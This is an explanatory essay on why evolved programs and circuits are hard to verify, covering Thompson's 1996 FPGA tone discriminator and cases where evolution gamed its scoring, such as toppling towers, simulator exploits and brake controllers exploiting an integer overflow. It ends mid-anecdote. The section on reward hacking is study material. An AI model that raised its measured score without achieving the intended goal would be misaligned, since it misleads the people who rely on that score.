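# Programs and designs made by evolutionary search: why they are hard to verify and when using them becomes dangerous

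## How evolutionary search makes a program, and what it takes to check one

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that produce circuits, programs, formulas and other designs by random variation and selection. A person supplies a way to score solutions. The computer generates many candidates, scores them, builds new ones from the better ones, and repeats until a candidate scores well enough. When the candidates are programs or formulas, the method is called genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza set out in a 1992 book.

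Evolutionary search is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what a solution will look like. An engineer who cannot design a good filter may still be able to tell a better filter from a worse one, and that is enough to run an evolutionary search. But a run can end with a program that passes every trial while nobody, including the person who started the run, knows how it works. How much that matters depends on what people can find out about the program in other ways and what they want to use it for.

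### The loop, and a small run by hand

Each pass through the loop starts with a population of candidates. An evaluator, which may be a simulator, a set of software tests or a bench of instruments, runs every candidate and scores it with a fixed rule called the fitness function. Selection then favours high scorers but can still pick lower ones. In tournament selection, a common scheme, the software draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them as a parent, so a mediocre candidate can become a parent if the others drawn are worse. The software then produces the next population from the parents and repeats the loop. Selection takes no account of how a candidate works beyond its score.

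Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The tree for the formula x·x + 1 has a plus sign at the top with two branches below it. One branch is a multiplication sign with two x's under it, and the other is the number 1. Trees are convenient because the software can replace any branch with another and the result is still a formula that runs. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from another.

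Suppose the hidden rule is x² + x, and the evaluator has only the correct outputs for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Formulas can use x, whole numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication. The fitness function adds up the errors at the four points, so a lower score is better and zero is perfect. The search starts with four random formulas.

| Formula | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
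| Correct output | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | |
| x + 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| x·x + 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| x − 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |

Suppose x + 2 and x·x + 1 win their tournaments and become parents. Crossover swaps the 2 in the first with the branch x·x in the second. One child is x + x·x, which has an error of zero. The other is 2 + 1, which equals the original constant 3 and has the same error of 16. The original constant 3 also beats x − 1 in a tournament, and mutation turns it into 3·x, which gives 0, 3, 6 and 9 and has an error of 4.

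The run has found the rule by luck, though selection improved the odds. The first parent has three places to cut and the second has five, so fifteen swaps are possible, and only two of them produce the right formula. Real runs make up for poor odds by using many more candidates. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a 2003 tutorial from the company Genetic Programming Inc. that works through a similar problem, puts a practical population at thousands or millions of candidates, with crossover applied to about 90% of them and mutation to about 1%.

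Random formulas often divide by zero, so the tutorial's evaluator uses a "protected" division that returns 1 in that case. The sample run soon produces x divided by x, which the evaluator treats as the constant 1, even at x = 0. In a system with ordinary arithmetic, that formula fails at zero. Even a formula that anyone can read may therefore depend on special rules in the evaluator used to evolve it.

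### Opaque solutions and opaque searches

An evolved program as short as x + x·x is easy to understand, but larger ones tend to be opaque, meaning that people cannot follow their workings well enough to predict what they will do in new conditions. A program written by hand has an author who planned it and can answer questions about it. Its parts also have separate jobs, so a reader can study the code that sorts records without first understanding the code that prints them. An evolved program has none of these advantages. Selection acts on the total score, so a fragment survives if the candidates that contain it do well, whether it does one job, contributes a little to five, or does nothing. Evolved programs also tend to grow far larger than the task requires, so people have to read more code to learn how they work.

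In 1998, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compared the difficulty of understanding evolved programs to that of biologists studying the products of natural evolution. She wrote that these programs often contain many irrelevant components attached to the core that makes them work, and that finding this core by hand is laborious and sometimes almost impossible. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, reprints her passage. It also cites Blay Whitby, who in 1996 called software built with neural networks or genetic algorithms "inscrutable", meaning that people can test it on many cases and know that it works, but will usually never know exactly how.

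Evolution can also produce programs that people can read. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) uses it to explain models that nobody can read, such as a collection of up to two thousand decision trees. The method samples the model's answers near one input and evolves a short formula that imitates the model there. One of the resulting formulas amounts to adding two inputs and a constant. How readable an evolved solution is depends mostly on its size and the building blocks it may use. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) adds that some problems need a complicated solution, which no amount of tidying will make simple. If the problem is simple but the evolved solution is complicated, a simpler solution exists, although it may be hard to find.

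Zhou and colleagues treat the solution and the search that found it as separate subjects for explanation. This distinction is useful because a search full of chance can produce a transparent result, as the run above did. It is also possible to log every mutation in a run of a million candidates, replay the run exactly, and still have a program that nobody understands. A growing number of tools explain the search. *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026), for instance, mentions search trajectory networks, which map the path a run took through the possible solutions. Such a map can reveal that a search got stuck, but it does not establish that the resulting solution is safe to use.

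An opaque search also makes results harder to repeat or compare. Daida, Ampy and colleagues demonstrated this in 1999 in *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*. They compared a standard system with a supposedly "improved" one that was functionally the same. In 600 runs on a simple formula-fitting problem, the "improved" system got 219 perfect results, against 3 for the standard one. The only difference that mattered was the range of the random constants, which was −1 to 1 in one system and −1000 to 1000 in the other. In a second trial they changed only the interval from which they took the data points, and got 219 against 18. In a third, on a simulated robot that follows walls, they changed only the random number generator and got 52 against 37, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. Of 67 genetic programming papers at a 1998 conference,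 65 left out at least one setting of these kinds. The reputation of a search method is therefore a weak basis for judging a program it produced, and anyone judging the program has to check it directly.

### What a clean test record proves

Verifying a solution means establishing that it meets its specification, a statement of everything the solution must and must not do. There are broadly four ways to do this: testing, measurement, analysis and formal proof.

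Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. It requires no understanding of the program's inside, so it is the natural check for an evolved program, but the small example shows the difficulty. The formula x² + x + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) also scores a perfect zero on the four data points, because the last term vanishes at each of them. At x = 4 it gives 44, where the right answer is 20. Infinitely many formulas pass the four tests and disagree everywhere else. But if the tester knows that a candidate contains no power of x above the cube, four matches are a complete proof, since two different formulas of that kind can agree at three points at most. How much the same four tests prove therefore depends on what the tester knows about the program's inside, and with an opaque program the tester knows very little.

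Statistical testing can still bound a program's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that the program passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. This is called the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1%, because a program that fails once in every thousand uses would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty.

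Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) brought the rule to surgeons' attention in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without any disasters. None of the published series they examined contained a major injury to a blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the data were still compatible with a true rate from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

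The rule also requires that the tests be independent of one another, resemble the situations the program will meet in use, and differ from the tests that steered the search, because the search kept the candidate for passing those. A held-out test, one that played no part in selection, meets the last condition but doesn't change the rule's arithmetic.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose failure kills people, such as aircraft controls. A usual requirement for such software is a failure probability of no more than one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for even one failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with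 10,000 copies running side by side, and one failure is far too little data for a confident estimate. By the rule of three, meeting the requirement would take about three billion missions without a failure, or some 3.4 million years with one copy.

They then considered the obvious ways around this problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

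Another option is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails once in a million runs, the voting system would fail only about three times in a trillion, provided the failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. There is no obvious reason to expect better of programs from three evolutionary runs, and if the runs use the same fitness function, they share its omissions.

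Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system that can be tested in a practical amount of time. If a program receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They ruled this out for aircraft, whose controls take in ten or more inputs a second, and pointed out that somebody or something also has to decide whether each answer is right. This exception matters more for evolved designs, since many of them do slow or occasional work that a fast, accurate simulator can imitate.

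Later writers have not overturned the main result. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, it also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

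All of this also applies to software written by people. Aircraft rely on such software because reviewers can examine its design and the reasons for that design, as well as its test statistics. Users of an opaque evolved program have only the test statistics.

### Measurement, analysis and proof

Engineers check physical designs by measuring them, much as they check programs by testing them. For an evolved circuit or antenna, they might record its output, its power consumption or its response across a range of frequencies. These readings come from the real object, so they catch errors that a simulator would miss. However, they apply only to that object under the conditions of the test. To predict how another copy would behave, or how the same one would behave in a hotter room, an engineer needs some understanding of which physical effects the design relies on.

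Analysis can sometimes supply that account. It includes reading the code, tracing which parts affect which outputs, and deleting pieces to find out what breaks. Some of its limits are practical, as Mitchell described. Zhou and colleagues also caution that explanations people construct after the fact usually approximate the real system, seldom cover all of its behaviour, and can introduce errors of their own. Even a plausible explanation of an evolved program therefore needs testing.

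There is also a limit in principle, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a question about behaviour has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, such as "does it ever print the number 7?", no single method can answer it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a method could always tell whether a program prints a 7, it could also be used to tell whether any program P stops. One could write a new program that runs P, throws away P's output, and then prints a 7. The new program prints a 7 exactly when P stops, so the method would do what Turing had proved impossible.

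Despite the theorem, people can still prove a great deal about one particular program, and the theorem does not apply to programs from restricted languages. The formulas in the worked example, for instance, have no loops, always stop, and are easy to analyze with algebra. The theorem applies equally to evolved programs and programs written by people. In practice, though, a careful programmer writes programs that are easy to check, with simple loops and separate parts. Evolutionary search does not favor such programs unless someone builds that preference into the allowed ingredients or the score.

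Formal proof, the strongest of the four, is a machine-checked demonstration that a program meets a stated specification on every allowed input, including those nobody thought to test. For x + x·x, the proof is a line of algebra that covers every number. Engineers have proved properties of compilers, operating system kernels and flight control software. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if the designers have built the system to suit it. An evolved program has no designers to do this, but a proof may still succeed if the program is short or the property simple.

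The other limit is the specification. MIRI quotes John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that formal methods were slow and practical only for fairly modest systems, and that their guarantees were limited by how well the specifier could foresee the conditions and hazards of use. Proof software has since improved, which weakens his objection about effort but not the one about foresight. For example, a proof that a controller never lets a machine exceed a certain speed does not help when the danger comes from the machine standing still.

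### Overfitting and reward hacking

An evolved candidate can earn a high score and still be useless in two quite different ways, and each calls for a different check.

A program overfits when it does well on the tests used for selection and worse on others. If the only data points are at x = 0 and x = 2, the formula 3·x matches x² + x, but at x = 10 it gives 30 instead of 110.

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving the purpose the score stands for. For example, if a delivery-planning program is scored on the average lateness of the parcels it delivers, it can improve its score by never delivering the difficult ones.

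A held-out test exposes the first failure, because trying 3·x on a few new values makes the error plain. The same test can miss the second failure entirely, because on a new set of parcels with the same scoring rule, the planner leaves the difficult ones behind again and scores just as well as before. More data does not help, because the fault is in the fitness function, which captured only part of the specification. Someone has to notice the undelivered parcels, either by looking at what the program does or by measuring something the score left out.

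Zhou and colleagues give much the same two failures, an error in the problem definition and a spurious relationship in the data, as a reason to want explanations of evolved solutions. They also list questions that their field has not explored enough, including how to verify these solutions and how much knowledge of the problem that takes.

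## The tone discriminator of 1996: a working circuit that resisted explanation

The best-known opaque solution from evolutionary search is a small electronic circuit that tells a high tone from a low one. Adrian Thompson evolved it at the University of Sussex by testing every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator, and described the work in 1996 in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The finished circuit worked almost perfectly, but Thompson could not say how. In 1999 he and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained most of it. They could not explain the part that measures time, but they could still answer whether the circuit might suddenly fail after working well for a long time, which any engineer would ask before using it.

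### A hundred cells and no clock

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a type of chip that users can rewire by writing to its memory. It holds a grid of small cells, and the bits in memory determine which logical operation each cell performs and how it exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 grid. Each cell took 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The number of possible strings has 542 digits. None of them could damage the chip, so the search could try any string.

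The circuit received a square wave at either 1 or 10 kilohertz (thousands of cycles per second) and had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the wave, or with a resistor and capacitor to filter it, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell passes a signal on within five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while the two waves repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond. The cells therefore had to distinguish between intervals tens or hundreds of thousands of times longer than their own delays, which many people thought would be impossible.

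The search began with 50 random strings. For each new generation, the software copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones. The top-ranked string was expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover, which happened 70% of the time, joined the front of one parent's string to the back of another's. Mutation flipped 2.7 of the 1,800 bits on average. Each evaluation took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 candidates needed about two weeks.

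### What the score rewarded

To evaluate a candidate, the software loaded its bits onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone. During each burst an integrator, an instrument that adds up voltage over time, recorded how high the output had been overall. The fitness function combined the ten readings:

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

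where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

A candidate scores well if its average output voltage differs greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars discard the sign, so either tone may get the high output. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is high half the time for both tones, so it should score zero. But the integrator measured the two waves slightly differently, which gave these useless circuits a small positive score. With both constants set to 1, the search got stuck on these circuits because every small change lowered the score. Thompson chose constants that brought their score down to zero.

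Earlier experiments had also failed, because their evaluator recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1. A search that proceeds by small changes needs a score that rises with slight improvements, and this evaluator did not provide one.

The best of the 50 random strings produced a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1100 it held its output almost perfectly high for the low tone but still copied the high one. That behavior had disappeared by generation 1400, when the output was mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone, with very strange waveforms. By generation 2800 this pattern had reversed. At generation 3500 the output looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen, although rare spikes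 persisted until about generation 4100. Nothing visibly changed over a further thousand generations, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5000 as the final one.

### Digital parts in an analogue circuit

A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. It amplifies so strongly that its output normally swings to one of two extremes, which engineers call 0 and 1. Treating the output as simply 0 or 1 works only if every gate has time to settle before its inputs change. Digital designers therefore coordinate the gates with a clock or similar signals, and they tightly control feedback loops, the paths by which a gate's output returns to its own input.

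Thompson imposed no such rules. The score depended only on the output voltage, so the search could keep a circuit whose gates hovered between 0 and 1 or fed back into themselves at full speed. Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers therefore divide a design into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another. An evolutionary search on a real chip does not need the equations, because running the circuit produces the result of all those interactions.

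Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the wiring and cells. Next, a program picked cells at random and clamped them, holding their outputs at a constant 0 or 1. If performance dropped, it released the cell; otherwise it left the cell clamped. Some cells had so little influence that the program did not detect the effect of clamping any one of them, but clamping all of them noticeably reduced performance. In these cases he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

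Thompson could not clamp the remaining 32 cells without harming the circuit's performance. Several had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these, in the top-left corner, caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Another, near the bottom right, had two active connections running through it. When Thompson clamped its own logic output, which led nowhere, the circuit's performance fell severely. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which an ordinary logic diagram shows.

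### Heat, cold and a new patch of silicon

Thompson tested the circuit on tones not used in selection. At the normal chip temperature of 31.2 °C, the output stayed high for every frequency he tried above 4.5 kHz and low for every one below 1.6 kHz. In between, it alternated between the two, spending more time high as the frequency rose. The circuit could therefore distinguish tones beyond the two used in selection, with a comfortable margin around both.

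Changes in temperature used up that margin. Thompson heated the chip by placing a 60-watt light bulb near it and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

| Chip temperature | Output for the 10 kHz tone | Output for the 1 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | Steady high | Mostly low, with brief jumps high |
| 31.2 °C | Steady high | Steady low |
| 43.0 °C | Mostly high, with brief drops low | Steady low |

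Heat raised the frequencies at which the circuit switched, and cold lowered them. That makes sense because the circuit could measure time only through the physical properties of its parts, which vary with temperature. During the evolutionary run, the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of its normal temperature, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Outside it, errors increased gradually, whereas an ordinary digital circuit usually behaves the same at every temperature up to its limit and then fails abruptly.

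Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original region lost about 7% of its fitness. Another circuit came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region, and 100 more generations, about seven hours of evaluation, restored perfect behaviour. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region lost fitness, but another worked perfectly.

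### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson and Layzell spent months analyzing the circuit, according to *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's survey of the field. The circuit had no obvious division into parts with separate jobs, so Thompson and Layzell combined several methods. They drew logic diagrams, fed in unusual inputs, measured power consumption, simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from other components and examined its evolutionary ancestors.

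Thompson and Layzell first analysed the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The resulting diagram had several feedback loops that break the rules of digital design, but it also had many gates, such as AND and OR, in which one input can determine the output. An AND gate with a 0 on one input gives 0 whatever the other input does. When the incoming wave was high, a cascade of such gates cut every loop in two sections of the circuit, labelled A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in both sections settled to a fixed value and kept it until the wave went low again.

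The third section, C, contains a switch that selects one of two signals. While B is still, the switch selects its own output, which returns to it after about nine nanoseconds. This loop is most stable when it holds a constant value, and the output of the whole circuit comes from it.

The researchers next fed the circuit single pulses instead of continuous tones. It handled them, although the fitness function had not required it to. The output went high after a short pulse and low after a long one. It always reached its new value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, and the gap between pulses made no difference. The circuit was therefore measuring how long each pulse lasted.

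But the logic diagram implied that all the gates went still within the first 20 nanoseconds of a pulse and stayed that way until it ended. The pulses lasted 50,000 nanoseconds for the high tone and 500,000 for the low one, yet their length somehow determined what the circuit did afterwards.

Thompson and Layzell doubted this result and tested it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. This was difficult because test equipment can reach only a small region of such a chip, as Layzell (1998) complained in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, and because the extra wiring sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour under study. They still observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too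 brief to show up at the pin, and it found none in any loop.

A simulation never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, even with many different delays and stray electrical effects, though it did confirm that the gates settle within tens of nanoseconds. A copy built from separate small chips, with similar relative delays, did not work either. Whatever measured the time depended on some property of the original type of chip that both the simulation and the copy lacked.

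They then went back through the run to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details that should not matter, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

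From this, Thompson and Layzell could explain most of how the circuit worked. During a pulse, something in section A changes slowly and leaves it in a slightly different starting state. When the pulse ends, A begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on that state. Sections B and C turn the difference into a steady high or low output. They understood this second half in detail and reproduced it in simulation.

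It also accounted for the cells with no wired path to the output. All of them lie on or beside the wires that carry signals from A to the other two sections, where tiny delays are critical. Changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip. The cells, which are the circuit's most famous feature, were therefore adjusting the delays. The slow change in A was harder to explain. Thompson and Layzell ruled out ordinary circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and gates stuck between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

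### What they could say about the long run

Even a simple system with feedback can behave well for a long time and then switch to different behaviour, perhaps permanently, without any outside cause. An evaluator that tests each candidate for five seconds is very unlikely to catch this. Longer testing helps only slowly, as the rule of three shows.

Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation was enough to address this worry. The gates return to the same fixed state every time the incoming wave goes high, so they cannot accumulate hidden changes over hours or days that eventually alter their behaviour. They concluded that such long-term trouble was highly unlikely. The resets also make short tests more informative. Half a second of the low tone contains about 500 pulses, and each one resets the gates, so the test resembles 500 short trials more than one long one.

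The researchers could answer this narrow question because they knew what happened to the loops, and they did not need to know how the circuit measured time. Someone deciding whether to use an opaque design can take the same approach, which is more realistic than seeking a full explanation. They can decide which failures would matter, then look for a fact about the design that rules those failures out.

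However, the reset argument addresses only trouble that arises from a circuit's own dynamics, which Thompson and Layzell distinguished from trouble caused by heat, noise or ageing. The reset applies to the gates, but the unknown effect in section A must survive the reset, because it carries the length of the pulse through a period when every gate is still. If that effect drifted as the chip aged, the reset would not prevent the drift.

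For critical uses, they also proposed surrounding the evolved circuit with a simpler mechanism that detects failures and resets the circuit to a safe state. Engineers might be able to prove that this mechanism works even if they can't prove much about the circuit. But someone still has to know what the failures look like so that the mechanism can detect them.

### On other chips

In 1996, Thompson raised the possibility that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, but the test he reported moved it to another region of the same chip, where performance fell by 7%. By 1999, he and Layzell had tried a different chip and found that the circuit performed worse there. They gave no figure and did not say that it stopped working. Popular accounts often go further and say that it works on one chip and nowhere else. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a 2021 retelling in an electronics magazine,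 still presents the loss on other chips as something Thompson predicted, although he had observed it more than twenty years earlier. Gordon and Bentley overstate the 7% loss when they call the design "not portable" even to another area of the same chip.

For years it was hard to check any of this on new hardware. Thompson's chip came from one of the few product lines whose manufacturer published the meaning of every configuration bit, and the manufacturer discontinued the line soon afterwards. Makers of later chips kept this information secret or encrypted it. In 2015, engineers presented a full decoding of the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip, and experiments like Thompson's became practical again.

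Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, first measured how much chips of the same model differ. They ran a simple hand-written oscillator on four of them, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It produced no output on two of these and a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. These results are much closer to the popular story than anything Thompson reported about his own circuit.

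Their oscillator did not work very well on the chip it evolved on either. The evaluator counted pulses over one second and compared the total with a target, so a circuit with unevenly spaced pulses could get a perfect score. The winning circuit's pulses were irregular, and its frequency varied by as much as 100 cycles per second. Whitley and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the short counting period, a steep fitness function and the finer structure of modern chips.

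*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* repeated the tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40 chip in 2022, using software that can load more than 130 times as many candidates per second as earlier approaches. Speed matters because one experiment can require 250,000 reconfigurations (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022, *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*), which is also the number of evaluations in Thompson's run. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser version of the experiment, which used a physical material instead of the chip and tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator.

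### Evolving circuits for more than one set of conditions

A circuit evolved on one chip in one room can come to depend on anything that stays constant there. Similarly, a later search for an oscillator produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The obvious remedy is to vary the conditions during the search, and Thompson already planned to do this in 1996. He would test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score its performance across all of them. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer.

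He later carried out a version of the plan with five chips. Gordon and Bentley recount that he listed the conditions a circuit should tolerate, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences and position on the chip. He then continued the search from the original run's final population, keeping the chips at the limits of those conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases. This is encouraging, but five chips can cover only some of the combinations of conditions a circuit may meet, and the method does not protect against a condition that nobody thought to list.

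In another experiment, Thompson and Layzell tested candidates under similarly varied conditions and also supplied a 6-megahertz clock signal, which the circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used it. This time a standard digital simulation matched the real circuit exactly, so the design no longer depended on unknown physics, even though no rule had forced it to behave digitally. The design was still unusual, full of brief signals that a human engineer would probably have avoided. Because the experiment introduced both the varied conditions and the clock, it is hard to know how much each contributed to the improvement. The varied conditions may have helped because a candidate that relies on an effect that differs from chip to chip will score badly on some chips.

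For electronics that must survive extreme temperatures, NASA engineers instead proposed evolving a series of circuits, each of which would need to work over only a small part of the temperature range. Tech Briefs reports that an AND gate evolved for 27 °C gave a growing false signal as the temperature rose to 180 °C, so the engineers evolved a second gate for 180 °C.

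## Evolved creatures, controllers and circuits that scored well and did the wrong thing

Thompson's circuit did the job he had set, but how it worked was hard to explain. Other evolutionary runs have produced candidates that score very well but don't do the job at all, and the failure is easy to understand once somebody looks at the candidate. Researchers had swapped stories about such runs for years before Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes about evolutionary surprises of all kinds in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, chose from 90 submissions, and made the contributors they chose co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

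### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Their bodies were connected blocks, small neural networks turned the joints, and the search varied both together. Sims wanted creatures to move across land, so his fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds.

The early runs produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. When a rigid pole of height h topples about its foot, its middle ends up about h/2 to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is about h/20 per second. Making the pole slightly taller therefore always raises its score, and it needs no working joints. Walking takes several coordinated movements before it scores at all. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before the measurement began.

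Peter Krcah, who later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator, fixed one fault in his fitness function and then found another. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start. He therefore switched to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some very tall creatures then scored almost ten times better than before, which looked like a breakthrough. When Krcah watched them move, he saw that each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

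Errors in the simulator also let some of Sims's swimming creatures shoot through the water by twitching small body parts very quickly. The simulator computed motion by the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each small time step. This works for slow movements, but in fast ones the errors build up and add energy that has no physical source. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. The weight gains 1% more energy per step if ωΔt is 0.1, and 25% if it is 0.5.

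### Aircraft brakes and a number that rolled over

In the late 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to tape on two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) lists the controller's requirements. It must stop the aircraft within 335 metres, as near as possible to a target distance. The force in the cable must stay below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot must experience no more than 2.8 g, and the force on the hook must not exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear.

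These requirements conflict because the aircraft weigh anything from 4 to 25 tonnes. The most energetic landing involves 88.1 million joules, so stopping within 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. The same force would slow the lightest aircraft at 6.7 g. The controller does not receive the aircraft's mass. Every ten metres, it calculates a new pressure from the length of cable unwound and the speed of the drums.

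To score a program, the evaluator simulated 25 landings and added up penalties for overrunning and for excessive force on the cable, the hook and the pilot. A perfect program would score zero. Lehman and colleagues recount that Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt looked for a bug in the evolutionary software, found none, and turned to the simulator.

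The fault was in the calculation of the force where the hook meets the cable. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero, like a mileage counter passing 99,999. Some controllers braked so violently that the calculated force rolled over. The evaluator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave those controllers a perfect score.

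The 80 controllers Feldt reported in 1998 were much less impressive, which suggests the overflow no longer helped them. He tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. The best failed 392 and the worst failed 3,609. These extra landings ran on the same simulator, so they might not have revealed an error in it. The simulator also left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the stretching of the tape. Feldt warned that the evaluation environment was a "single point of failure" for every program developed with it.

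Feldt had wanted to produce many different controllers and let them vote, hoping that they would fail on different landings. The results support the earlier doubts about redundancy. On 22 of the 10,000 landings, 79 of the 80 controllers failed. Feldt formed every possible trio from the ten best programs, and only 41 of the 120 trios beat their own best member. The largest improvement reduced failures from 559 to 444. In his later thesis, he concluded that the procedure showed little potential for real fault-tolerant software.

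Feldt found the programs more useful for studying the requirements. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), he analysed 400 evolved controllers and noticed that some protected the pilot better but allowed more overruns, while others did the reverse. These failures are not equally serious, because many of the programs that broke the 2.8 g limit exceeded it only slightly, but an aircraft that overruns is still moving when the tape runs out. A fitness function that adds penalties together has to assign a weight to each kind of failure, so a program can make up for more failures of one kind by having fewer of another.

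### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria studies digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves inside a computer with occasional errors. They have no fitness function of the usual kind, because programs that copy themselves faster become more numerous. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain computational tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations. He tried to prevent faster copying because it would have confused the results.

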